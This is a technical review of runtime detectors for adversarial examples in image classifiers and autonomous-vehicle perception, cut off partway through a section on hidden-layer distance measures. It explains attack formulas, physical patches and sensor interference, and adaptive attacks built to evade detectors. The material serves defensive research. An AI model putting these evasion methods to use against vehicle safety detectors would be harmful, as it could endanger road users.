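# Detecting adversarial examples at runtime: how detectors work, what they cost on vehicle hardware, and how they are evaded

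## Adversarial examples and the task of a runtime detector

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the standard case, the attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and a classifier that had identified the object correctly now misidentifies it. Attacks that target a trained model without interfering with its training are called evasion attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the idea to 1988 and, for spam filters, to 2004. In 2013 two groups, one including Christian Szegedy and the other Battista Biggio, independently found that gradient-based optimisation produces such inputs effectively for neural networks.

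An attack detector (or detector) is a component that runs beside a model in use and is designed to flag adversarial inputs so that the system can reject them. The model it guards, called the protected model, may be an image classifier, an object detector (a network that finds and labels cars, people and signs in an image) or a network that drives. By the time Carlini and Wagner (2017) reviewed the field in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, researchers had turned to detecting adversarial examples because no published defence could make a network classify them correctly.

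### Definition and limits on size

Let l = C(x) be the class that a classifier assigns to a natural image x. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example if it is close to x and C(x′) ≠ l. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong class t and obtains C(x′) = t, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) adds the condition that a human must give x and x′ the same label. Without this condition, repainting a stop sign as a speed-limit sign would count as an attack, even though a classifier would be right to label it a speed-limit sign.

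No formula captures human judgement, so researchers limit the distance between x and x′ instead. Two measures recur, both usually computed on pixel values between 0 and 1:

- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single value: ‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance: ‖x′ − x‖₂ = √( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² ).

An L∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel, but only slightly. An L2 limit caps the total change, which the attacker can spread across the image or concentrate in a few pixels. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses typical limits for small-image classifiers, 8/255 in L∞ (about 3% of the brightness range) and 3.0 in L2. An image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 × 32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 values. Changing each of them by the full 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, well within the L2 limit. That limit would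 also allow the attacker to switch nine values from fully off to fully on. Carlini and Wagner (2016) caution in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no such distance perfectly measures what people perceive as similar.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why changes this small can overturn a classification, starting with a single linear unit, which multiplies n inputs by weights and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. With 3,072 inputs, m = 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the sum grows by about 9.6. Goodfellow and his co-authors argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for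 the same thing to happen.

### Three standard attacks

Most experiments on detectors use one of three attacks. In the formulas, θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label, and J or L for the loss, a measure of the model's error that training reduces.

The **fast gradient sign method (FGSM)**, from the same 2014 work, is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method computes once, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss, and then shifts each pixel by ε in the direction that does. On ImageNet photographs, an ε of 0.007, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, was enough to change the classification by GoogLeNet, a large classifier of the time.

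**Projected gradient descent (PGD)** repeats this step with a smaller stride α:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵏ, y)) ).

After each step, the projection Π moves the image to the nearest point within the permitted distance of the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better than PGD.

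The **Carlini-Wagner attack** turns the problem round. FGSM and PGD fix a budget and look for the most damaging change within it, whereas this attack looks for the smallest change that works:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′), with ℓ(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

Here Zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i before conversion to a probability. The attack uses gradient descent to keep the change to the image small while raising the target class t's score above every other class's. A binary search finds the constant c that balances these two goals. The parameter κ sets how far the target's score must exceed the others. At κ = 0 the image only just crosses into the wrong class, while larger values produce confident mistakes, which a detector that relies on the model being unsure may miss.

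### What an attacker at the roadside can produce

All three formulas assume that the attacker can set every pixel of the image that reaches the network. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025) calls such attacks digital, as distinct from physical ones. In a car, a digital attack needs write access to the data somewhere between the camera and the network. A person at the roadside doesn't have that access and must alter the scene or interfere with the camera itself.

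An attacker who works through the scene usually uses an adversarial patch, a visible printed or projected pattern that is confined to one region and misleads a model. The patch is limited in area, but the L∞ and L2 limits do not apply, so it can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes. Vassilev and colleagues describe black and white stickers on road signs that defeated a sign classifier, and note that object detectors are harder to fool because the pattern must work in several candidate boxes of different sizes. The pattern must also keep working as distance, angle and light change. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, explains that motion makes this hard because the attacker computes a fixed pattern in advance, while the camera's view of it changes as the vehicle moves. Attackers usually address this by optimising the pattern over many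 simulated views at once.

Tests on real cars are rarer than tests on datasets. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed, altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. The attackers had no access to the system's internals. The signs fall between the categories because the attackers kept the alterations inconspicuous to human drivers but delivered them on a physical object.

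The other route is to interfere with the sensor. A precisely aimed laser can change the colour a camera records for a traffic light, and ultrasound can shake the camera's stabiliser until the image blurs. Infrared light and electromagnetic signals also work. These attacks need equipment within range of the car, which an attacker can place at the roadside. Some methods combine the two routes. Zhang and colleagues describe a projector that casts its pattern in short bursts to evade anomaly detectors, and a patch that works together with an acoustic signal.

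Patches and interference are therefore the realistic threats on the road, but much of the evidence on detectors comes from pixel perturbations of small benchmark images. A good result against PGD on CIFAR-10 shows that a detector can pick up a faint disturbance spread over the whole image, but it is weak evidence that the detector can pick up a sticker. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that even these mostly relied on datasets or simulation, with only some including physical trials.

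### Where a detector can attach

In the usual modular design, a vehicle's camera data pass through a chain:

camera → object detector → tracker → planner → steering and brakes

For each frame, the object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. The tracker links boxes across frames into moving objects, a prediction step extrapolates their paths, and the planner chooses a trajectory. Khan and colleagues stress that each module relies on the output of the one before it, so an early error affects the later modules. The tracker can even strengthen the error. In the scheme of Zhang and colleagues, it can turn a false detection that appears in many but not all frames into a continuous false object by filling the gaps. Their analysis excludes end-to-end designs, in which one network goes from images to driving actions and need not produce a list of boxes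 for an adversarial-example detector to examine.

A detector can take its evidence from several places along this chain.

| Attachment point | What the detector reads | Possible sign of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The image before it enters the network | Unusual fine-grained texture or a conspicuous region |
| Hidden layers | The network's internal activations | A pattern unlike that of clean images of the same class |
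| Output | Labels, boxes and confidence scores | High uncertainty, or answers that change when the image is slightly blurred |
| Sequence of frames | Boxes and tracks over time | An object that appears, vanishes or jumps implausibly |
| Chip | Physical traces of the computation, such as power draw | A trace unlike those of clean images |

*Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (2026) lists methods that work at a network's input, hidden layers or output, and *AdvScan* (2026) detects adversarial examples from a chip's power use. Where a detector works determines what access its builder needs. Detectors that examine the input or measure power can guard a network whose inner workings the supplier keeps secret. A detector on the hidden layers requires access to those inner workings, and its builder must fit it to that particular network.

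### Score, threshold and error rates

Whatever data it uses, a detector computes an anomaly score g(x) and compares it with a threshold τ. It flags x if g(x) ≥ τ and accepts x otherwise.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far, for example, train a second network, the verifier, and define the score as g(x) = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the verifier gives to the class chosen by the protected classifier. They set the threshold τ using only clean images. For each predicted class, τ is the 95th percentile of the clean scores, so about 5% of clean images should trigger the detector. On new clean test images, the rate was 5.1% to 5.6%, depending on the dataset.

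That share is the false positive rate. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags. It is meaningful only alongside the false positive rate, because lowering the threshold raises both. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate. The AUC equals the chance that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

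A detector can have a high AUC and still catch no attacks at a low false positive rate. Suppose that ten clean images score 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.90, and four adversarial images score 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. Each adversarial image scores higher than nine of the ten clean ones, so 36 of the 40 possible pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.90. A threshold of 0.35 catches all four attacks at a false positive rate of 10%. If the operator cannot tolerate that one false alarm, the threshold must rise above 0.90, and the detector then catches nothing. With 1,000 clean images in the same proportions, no threshold with a false positive rate under 10% would catch any attacks, and the AUC would still be 0.90. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that are unusable in a car because false alarms add up over an hour of continuous camera frames.

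Real detectors show the same gap. On SVHN, a benchmark of house-number photographs, the verifier reached an AUC of 71.5% against a Carlini-Wagner-style attack built to fool both the classifier and the verifier. It caught 1.6% of the adversarial images at a false positive rate of 1%, and 2.4% at a rate of 5%, where flagging images at random would have caught about 5%. Against a similarly informed PGD attack, the AUC was only nine points higher, at 80.8%, but the verifier caught 41.7% of the adversarial images at a false positive rate of 5%.

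Another measure, the bypass rate, is the share of successful adversarial examples that the detector accepts as clean. It excludes altered images that fail to fool the protected model, since these do no harm even if the detector misses them. Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept only images confirmed to reach the attacker's target class. With their per-class thresholds, the bypass rate for the Carlini-Wagner-style attack on SVHN was 94.5%.

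### What the attacker knows

All these rates depend on how much the attacker knew. In their 2017 review, Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know about the detector and attacks only the protected model. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but does not have the trained detector or the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters.

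A static attack ignores the detector, while an adaptive attack is built to fool both the protected model and the detector. An attacker with full knowledge can add a third term to the Carlini-Wagner objective, such as d · max(g(x′) − τ, 0), which penalises detector scores above the threshold τ and is zero otherwise. Gradient descent then tries to keep the change to the input small while pushing the model towards a wrong label and the detector's score down to the threshold. An attacker with limited knowledge trains a substitute detector on similar data, makes examples that fool it, and relies on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another.

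Security researchers also speak of white-box, gray-box and black-box attackers, who have full, partial, and little or no knowledge of a system, respectively. Vassilev and colleagues classify adaptive attacks as white-box. These labels can mislead when a system has both a classifier and a detector. Carlini and Wagner describe a limited-knowledge attacker who may have the complete classifier but know nothing of the detector's parameters, and they call that attack black-box.

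A roadside attacker will rarely start with a car maker's parameters, but the 2019 road trial gives reason to doubt that static tests are sufficient, since its attackers fooled a commercial product without seeing inside it. Carlini and Wagner treat the static test as the minimum because a detector that fails against an attacker who does not know it exists will also fail against attackers who do. Passing the test is weak evidence that a detector is secure, as adaptive attacks later got past many published detectors that had passed it.

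## Networks trained to recognise attacked inputs

The most direct way to build a detector is to train a network to classify images as clean or attacked. The builder attacks each image in a clean set, labels the originals 0 and the attacked versions 1, and trains the network on both. The network outputs the probability that an input is adversarial, which serves as the anomaly score. Four groups published versions of this idea in 2017. They worked mostly with image classifiers on small benchmarks, and none tested road scenes or adversarial patches.

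### A branch on the protected classifier

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small network to a hidden layer of an image classifier. The group worked at Bosch, a supplier to car makers, and suggested that an alarm could switch off autonomous operation and call for a human. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on clean images in the usual way, then freeze its weights.
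2. Run one chosen attack against the frozen classifier for every training image. The clean and attacked images together form a balanced set, twice the size of the original.
3. Attach a small convolutional network, the branch, to one hidden layer, so that it receives activations the classifier computes anyway.
4. Train only the branch to predict the label, clean or adversarial.

Because the classifier's weights stay fixed, so do its predictions on clean images.

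The CIFAR-10 classifier was a 32-layer residual network with 91.3% accuracy. The attacks were FGSM, the basic iterative method (a forerunner of PGD that repeats the FGSM step) and DeepFool. DeepFool approximates the class boundaries as flat and steps across the nearest one, repeating until the label changes. The branch worked best against FGSM and the iterative method when attached to a middle layer, where the network has extracted fairly abstract features but still keeps the full resolution. A later layer was better for DeepFool.

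Metzen and his co-authors report accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing scores 50%. The branch scored above 80% for every attack that pushed the classifier's own accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that pushed it below 10%. People could not see the changes in any of these images. Accuracy does not separate missed attacks from false alarms. If the errors were evenly split between the two, a detector with 80% accuracy would wrongly flag 20% of clean images, or six a second from a camera running at 30 frames a second.

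The second test used larger photographs, from ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, and VGG16, a standard pretrained classifier. The branch sat after the fourth of VGG16's five pooling layers and consisted mainly of five 3 × 3 convolutions with 196 channels each. Its accuracy was at least 85% in every setting except the weakest L2 version of the iterative attack, where it did no better than chance. A branch trained on a stronger version of that attack reached 78% on the weak one, so the weak attack was detectable, but training on it directly had not produced a working detector.

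Such a branch adds few weights and little computation because it reuses the classifier's features. Based on the description above, it has about 2.3 million weights, compared with 138 million in VGG16, and would add about 1.6% to the number of multiplications on a standard 224 × 224 image. Most of a convolutional network's arithmetic happens in the layers that work at high resolution, and the branch starts after them, on a grid of only 14 × 14 positions.

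Metzen and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, which they call a dynamic adversary. It extends the iterative method with a second gradient:

xⁿ⁺¹ = Clip( xⁿ + α · [ (1 − σ) · sign(∇ₓ J_cls(xⁿ, y)) + σ · sign(∇ₓ J_det(xⁿ, 1)) ] ).

J_cls is the classifier's loss on the correct label y, and J_det is the branch's loss on the label "adversarial". The attack raises both losses so that the classifier mislabels the image and the branch classifies it as clean. The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between these two aims, and Clip keeps each pixel within the permitted distance of the original. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the attack cut the classifier's accuracy to under 30% and the branch's accuracy almost to chance.

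They then trained the branch against this attacker. A fixed set of attacked images is no longer enough, because the best attack changes whenever the branch does. The training procedure therefore creates new examples for every batch, altering each image with probability one half and drawing σ at random each time. After this training, the branch stayed above 70% accuracy for every σ when tested against the same kind of attack, with pixel changes of at most 1/255. Stronger adaptive attacks later evaded it.

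### An extra class, a separate network and a support vector machine

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, built the detector into the classifier by adding an output class for adversarial inputs. The classifier flags an input by assigning it to this class. They first trained an ordinary model and attacked its training images. They then trained a new model on batches that were two-thirds clean and one-third attacked, with every attacked image labelled as the extra class.

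On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, the new model flagged 99.9% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.3 and 83.8% of examples from the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which changes a few influential pixels instead of the whole image. The false positive rate was about 0.5%. Unlike a branch, this design alters the protected model, whose accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. On a set of Android apps, JSMA attacks on the malware classifier still succeeded after retraining, although they had to change up to 5.8 features of an app instead of 2.3.

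A third option is to train a separate binary classifier directly on the images, which leaves the protected model unchanged. In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) trained a classifier of this kind that exceeded 99% accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On CIFAR-10, it wrongly flagged 0.04% of clean images. This approach requires a second network that processes every image from raw pixels.

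A separate detector network needs only the camera image as input, so it suits a car maker that buys its perception model as a sealed product. The car maker still needs adversarial examples to train the detector. If the supplier gives no access to the model's gradients, the car maker must generate these examples on a substitute model, and they may differ from those an attacker would produce against the real one.

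Detectors that examine only the image also lose some sensitivity. In *Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) note that ordinary image networks are poorly suited to detection because average pooling blends neighbouring pixels, which suppresses faint, noise-like perturbations. Their detector's image stream therefore omits average pooling from the early layers and adds shortcut connections that carry the weak signal forward. A second stream uses the protected model's gradients to examine how the model's confidence would respond to changes in each pixel. On ImageNet, the image stream alone was 92.2% accurate against the Carlini-Wagner attack and 76.2% accurate against DDN, an attack that makes especially small changes. Using both streams raised accuracy to 96.1% and 91.5%, respectively.

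A separate detector can be small. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces each image to 51 numbers that describe its frequency spectrum, brightness gradients, edges and texture, and its distance from a reference set of normal images. A shallow classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters then labels the image as normal or attacked. It reached 97.8% to 99.75% accuracy on attacks included in its training, without access to the protected model.

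Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, went back to the hidden layers but replaced the branch with a support vector machine, a classifier that compares each input with stored examples. SafetyNet takes the activations of a late layer and rounds each to one of two or four levels, which turns the image into a discrete code c. The score is

f(c) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp( −‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ² ) + b,

where the cᵢ are codes of training images, yᵢ their labels, αᵢ learned weights and b a constant. Here σ is the width of the region around each stored code, and when it is small, the score barely changes unless c is close to one of them. The rounding and the narrow regions are meant to leave an adaptive attacker without a usable gradient.

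Lu and his co-authors tested SafetyNet on a classifier that judges whether a photograph and its depth map show a real scene. They attacked it using a smoothed copy of the detector, which restored the gradients. The attack raised the share of fake scenes accepted as real from 9.7% to 16.3%, compared with 26.3% under attack when the same classifier was protected by a branch like Metzen's. SafetyNet also flagged 11.6% of unaltered real scenes, which is far too many for a moving car.

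### Attacks and images absent from training

The high scores above mostly come from tests that used the same attack as in training. An attacker has no reason to use that attack, and results change sharply with a different one, even if the attacker does not try to evade the detector.

| Detector and data | Trained on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 100% detected |
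| Gong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 0.3% detected |
| Grosse and colleagues, MNIST | JSMA | FGSM, ε = 0.275 | 96.6% detected |
| Grosse and colleagues, MNIST | FGSM, ε = 0.275 | JSMA | 9.6% detected |
| Metzen and colleagues, ImageNet subset | DeepFool (L2) | FGSM | 84% accuracy |
| Metzen and colleagues, ImageNet subset | FGSM | DeepFool (L2) | 61% accuracy |

In all three studies, detectors trained on attacks that change the image only slightly also recognised cruder attacks, but detectors trained on cruder attacks mostly failed to recognise the subtler ones. This is probably because a detector learns the patterns of one algorithm. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by exactly ε, a regular pattern that is easy to learn, but JSMA never produces it. Gong and his co-authors compare the difference between attacks to the difference between the CIFAR-10 and SVHN image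 sets, where there is no reason to expect a network trained on one to work on the other.

Training a detector on the subtlest available attack is sensible, but the detector won't always recognise other attacks. On the ImageNet subset, a branch trained on the L∞ version of DeepFool scored between 81% and 91% on all five attacks tested, but on CIFAR-10, branches trained on DeepFool transferred poorly. Lu and colleagues trained SafetyNet and a branch on one L∞ attack and tested them on others, and SafetyNet did better. They credit its rounding, which removes fine detail that the detector might otherwise learn by mistake.

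Training a detector on several attacks helps it detect those attacks. Gong's classifier exceeded 99% on both FGSM and JSMA after training on both. *NeuroTrace* (2026), which trains a detector on graphs of a network's internal activity, cautions that such a result doesn't show how well the detector handles unseen attacks, since every attack in the test was also in the training data. For a stricter test that leaves whole families of attacks out of training, *NeuroTrace* trains on white-box attacks and tests on black-box ones, then does the reverse. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) tests on unseen attacks and unseen datasets separately, with a threshold set on clean images for a false positive rate of about 2%.

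Recent detectors are much better at detecting unfamiliar attacks than those of 2017. Yang and colleagues' small classifiers were 86.2% to 99.6% accurate when tested on a different attack from the one used in training. The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), trained on FGSM and PGD, caught 98% to 100% of examples from four other attacks, but its accuracy of 93.5% to 97.5% implies that it also flagged 5% to 11% of clean images. When the attacks targeted a network other than the one used in training, it caught at least 93% of adversarial examples, but the implied false positive rate was as high as 19%.

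Some detectors use general-purpose CLIP-style models, which measure how well an image matches a written description. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) compare each image with a fixed list of general descriptions and train a small network on the pattern of matches. The network separates clean from attacked images well for attacks it has trained on and somewhat less well for others. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses no labelled attacks, so its method does not depend on a particular training attack.

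A detector can also raise false alarms on clean images that differ from its training data. In the depth-map experiment, SafetyNet flagged 79% of heavily compressed but unattacked JPEG images. Rejecting them suited that application, which treated them as fakes, but in a car these detections would be false alarms. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes a similar problem in particle physics, where a detector trained only on simulated collisions flagged some real, clean ones as adversarial. Developers who train on simulated roads or fair-weather footage should expect the same problem until they have measured the false positive rate on their own cameras, at night and in rain.

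### Moving a detector to a new network

A detector that reads the protected model's hidden layers also fails when a software update replaces that model, because the new network represents images differently. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, another ten-class photograph benchmark. Reusing a detector without adaptation gave an average AUC of 0.299, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

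GraphRectify keeps the part of the detector that weighs the evidence and retrains only the part that reads the network. It summarises the activations at four depths as four vectors of 128 numbers. A small graph network, which passes information between the vectors according to their similarity, then computes the score. When the classifier changes, the graph network stays frozen. New layers produce vectors vᵢᵗ from the new classifier, and a small correction network Rᵢ adjusts each one by comparing it with the vector vᵢˢ that the old classifier produces for the same image:

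ṽᵢ = vᵢᵗ + η · tanh( Rᵢ(vᵢᵗ, vᵢˢ) ), with η = 0.1.

The tanh function limits every correction to at most 0.1 per component, so the new network's own features still dominate.

The adapted detector had an average AUC of 0.877 across all tests, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. The gain was largest when moving from ResNet18 to MobileNetV2, a compact design for small devices, where the AUC was 0.850 against 0.781. With only 1% of the training data, the detector trained from scratch did better, with an AUC of 0.789 against 0.764. This weakens the case for transfer when a developer has few labelled examples for the new model, which is when it would be most useful.

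The method also has to run both the old and new classifiers on every image. A developer who switched to MobileNetV2 to save computing time would have to keep the larger ResNet18 running just for the detector. Training from scratch takes more work up front but removes the need to run the old classifier.

These AUC figures come from adaptive attacks, a harder test than most trained detectors face. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the adapted detector classified only 70.8% of images correctly, compared with 66.5% for the one trained from scratch. In every experiment, the attacks gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and fooling the detector. Metzen's original branch fell close to chance only at particular weightings, so an attacker who tuned the weights could well push GraphRectify's results lower.

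## Statistical scores on inputs and hidden activations

A statistical detector models clean data and flags inputs that do not fit the model. Unlike a detector trained on particular attacks, the basic method needs no adversarial examples, although several of the methods below use some to tune or combine their scores. It can also flag inputs that are unusual but not adversarial, such as images affected by fog or a dirty lens, or images of a rare road sign.

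### Principal components and image statistics

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, built one of the first such detectors from principal component analysis. This technique finds the directions u₁, u₂, … along which clean images vary, ordered from the largest variance λ₁ to the smallest. In photographs, a few leading components capture broad areas of light and colour and account for most of the variance. The last components capture fine differences between neighbouring pixels, which hardly vary from one clean image to the next. The detector subtracts the mean image μ and computes

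zᵢ = uᵢᵀ(x − μ) / √λᵢ.

The anomaly score is the variance of the late coefficients.

Dividing by √λᵢ makes small perturbations easier to detect. If an attack changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 and the change spreads evenly over all 3,072 components, each projection moves by about 0.03. That shift is too small to notice along a component where clean images have a standard deviation of 5, but it amounts to about three standard deviations along one where they have a standard deviation of 0.01.

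Carlini and Wagner traced this method's early success on MNIST largely to the border pixels, which are black in nearly every clean digit but not in the attacked ones. They found no such difference on CIFAR-10. The method also scales badly, because a full set of components for a 1920 × 1080 colour frame would fill a matrix with nearly 39 trillion entries. A car could therefore apply it only to small crops, such as individual signs.

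Other input detectors replace the pixels with a few summary statistics. Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021), in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, assume that perturbations disturb regularities that natural photographs share. Their detector subtracts the local average brightness from each pixel and divides the result by the local contrast. It then fits bell-shaped curves to these values and passes the curves' parameters, such as shape and variance, to a binary classifier. Because this classifier learns from attacked images, it may also miss unfamiliar attacks. Rain, sensor noise and compression also alter local contrast. The experiments covered only MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

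### Two-sample tests on batches

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Grosse and colleagues applied one to adversarial examples in the same 2017 paper in which they added an extra class to the classifier. They reason that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the one the classifier learned, since otherwise it would classify them correctly. This argument establishes that the distributions differ, but not how large the difference is or how many inputs a test needs to detect it.

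Their test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a clean reference set X, a set of new inputs Y and a similarity measure κ, called a kernel,

MMD² = average κ(x, x′) + average κ(y, y′) − 2 · average κ(x, y).

If both sets come from the same distribution, inputs resemble the other set as much as their own, and the terms cancel. The test repeatedly resamples the data and recomputes the MMD to find how large a value chance alone would produce. On handwritten digits, Android apps and medical data, it confidently identified adversarial sets with 10 to 100 inputs, and 50 were often enough. Grosse and her co-authors acknowledge that optimisation-based attacks can defeat their approach.

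A camera delivering 30 frames a second takes 1.7 seconds to collect 50 frames, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 23 metres. Even collecting ten frames takes a third of a second, during which the car travels 4.6 metres. A sliding window would give a new result with every frame, but an attack would still have to fill enough of the window to be detected. The alarm also applies to the whole window and doesn't identify the altered frames.

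The test also assumes independent samples, and successive video frames are not independent. Fifty successive frames of one street resemble each other far more than fifty reference images from many streets do, so the test could reject a window of clean frames. The car would need reference images matched to its current surroundings.

In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of inputs needed. They found that MMD responds mainly to shifts in the average of the classifier's features, while adversarial examples often change how widely the features spread. Their detector, also called USAD, therefore combines two other statistics, both computed on f(x), the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer.

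The first is the variance discrepancy. With a Gaussian kernel ℓ, which equals 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart, the spread of a set Z is

V(Z) = 1 − average ℓ(f(z), f(z′)) over all pairs in Z,

and the discrepancy is VD = (V(X) − V(Y))².

The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) is based on how much an image's features change when noise is added to the image. USAD makes 200 copies of an image, adds faint random noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 to each copy, and runs the copies through the classifier. The covariance matrix of the resulting features shows how much they vary and in which directions. Adversarial examples tend to lie close to a class boundary, so their features should respond to the noise differently from those of clean images. PCD is the MMD between the covariance matrices of the reference set and those of the new batch.

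USAD puts the two values in a vector t and computes T = tᵀ Σ⁻¹ t, where Σ describes how they vary together on clean batches. To set the threshold, it pools the reference and new images, randomly splits them into two groups 100 times and takes the 95th percentile of the resulting scores. If the new images come from the reference distribution, it flags at most 5% of batches.

USAD detected essentially every batch of ten adversarial CIFAR-10 images generated with PGD at ε = 4/255. The best MMD-based competitor detected 75%, and a recent single-kernel version detected 29%. The variance discrepancy alone did as well as USAD in this test, but against an adaptive attack it flagged 19% of ten-image batches, compared with USAD's 82%.

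These batches contained only adversarial images. The next table shows how often USAD, with 100 reference images, flagged batches that were mostly clean, with the adversarial images made by PGD at ε = 8/255.

| Adversarial share of the batch | 50 images | 200 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |

Since the false positive rate is about 5%, a detection rate of 5.0% is no better than chance. Zhou et al. show that when the adversarial share of the images halves, detection requires roughly four times as many effective samples. The effective sample size is nm/(n + m) for n reference images and m new images, so with 100 reference images it can never exceed 100, however many new images the detector collects.

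Zhou and colleagues also tested USAD on video, comparing attacked 40-frame clips with clean clips of the same action class. It detected 81.5% of the 65 attacked videos and raised no false alarms. These clips resemble a camera stream more closely than shuffled photographs do, but a car has no clean clip of the road ahead for comparison.

Harmless changes in the data raise the false positive rate. On CIFAR-10.1, a later set of clean photographs resembling CIFAR-10, the two statistics wrongly flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of batches instead of 5%. When the threshold was raised to allow only 1% false positives on this set, over 99% of fully adversarial batches were still caught. The change from day to night is probably much larger than the difference between these two image sets, and a threshold high enough to tolerate it would miss more attacks.

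Even the nominal 5% false-alarm rate is too high for driving. With non-overlapping windows of ten frames at 30 frames a second, it would produce nine false alarms a minute. An operator can choose a lower rate α, but the test then needs at least 1/α − 1 reshuffles, or it can never raise an alarm. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would take about 10,800 reshuffles per window instead of 100.

USAD is also slow because of the noisy copies. With 50 reference and 50 new images on a high-end graphics processor (GPU), a test took 0.13 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 seconds on ImageNet. Testing with the variance discrepancy alone took about 0.015 seconds on both datasets.

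### Density and distance in hidden layers

Detectors that judge each frame separately can compare its hidden activations with those of known clean images. The simplest comparison measures how crowded the neighbourhood is. Feinman and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used a kernel density estimate in the last hidden layer:

K(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σᵢ exp( −‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖² / σ² ).

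Here Xₜ contains the clean training images of class t, the class the model predicted, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. If an attack makes the model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the image's features lie in the speed-limit region, but they may be in a part of it with few real speed-limit signs. K(x) is then small, so the anomaly score, −log K(x), is high. A very small σ makes every new image look isolated, and a very large one makes all images look alike.

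Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how the neighbours are arranged. In a space of d dimensions, the number of points within a radius r grows roughly as rᵈ, so when d is large, most neighbours lie near the outer edge. Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimated d from the distances r₁, …, rₖ to the k nearest clean images:

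LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σᵢ log(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹.

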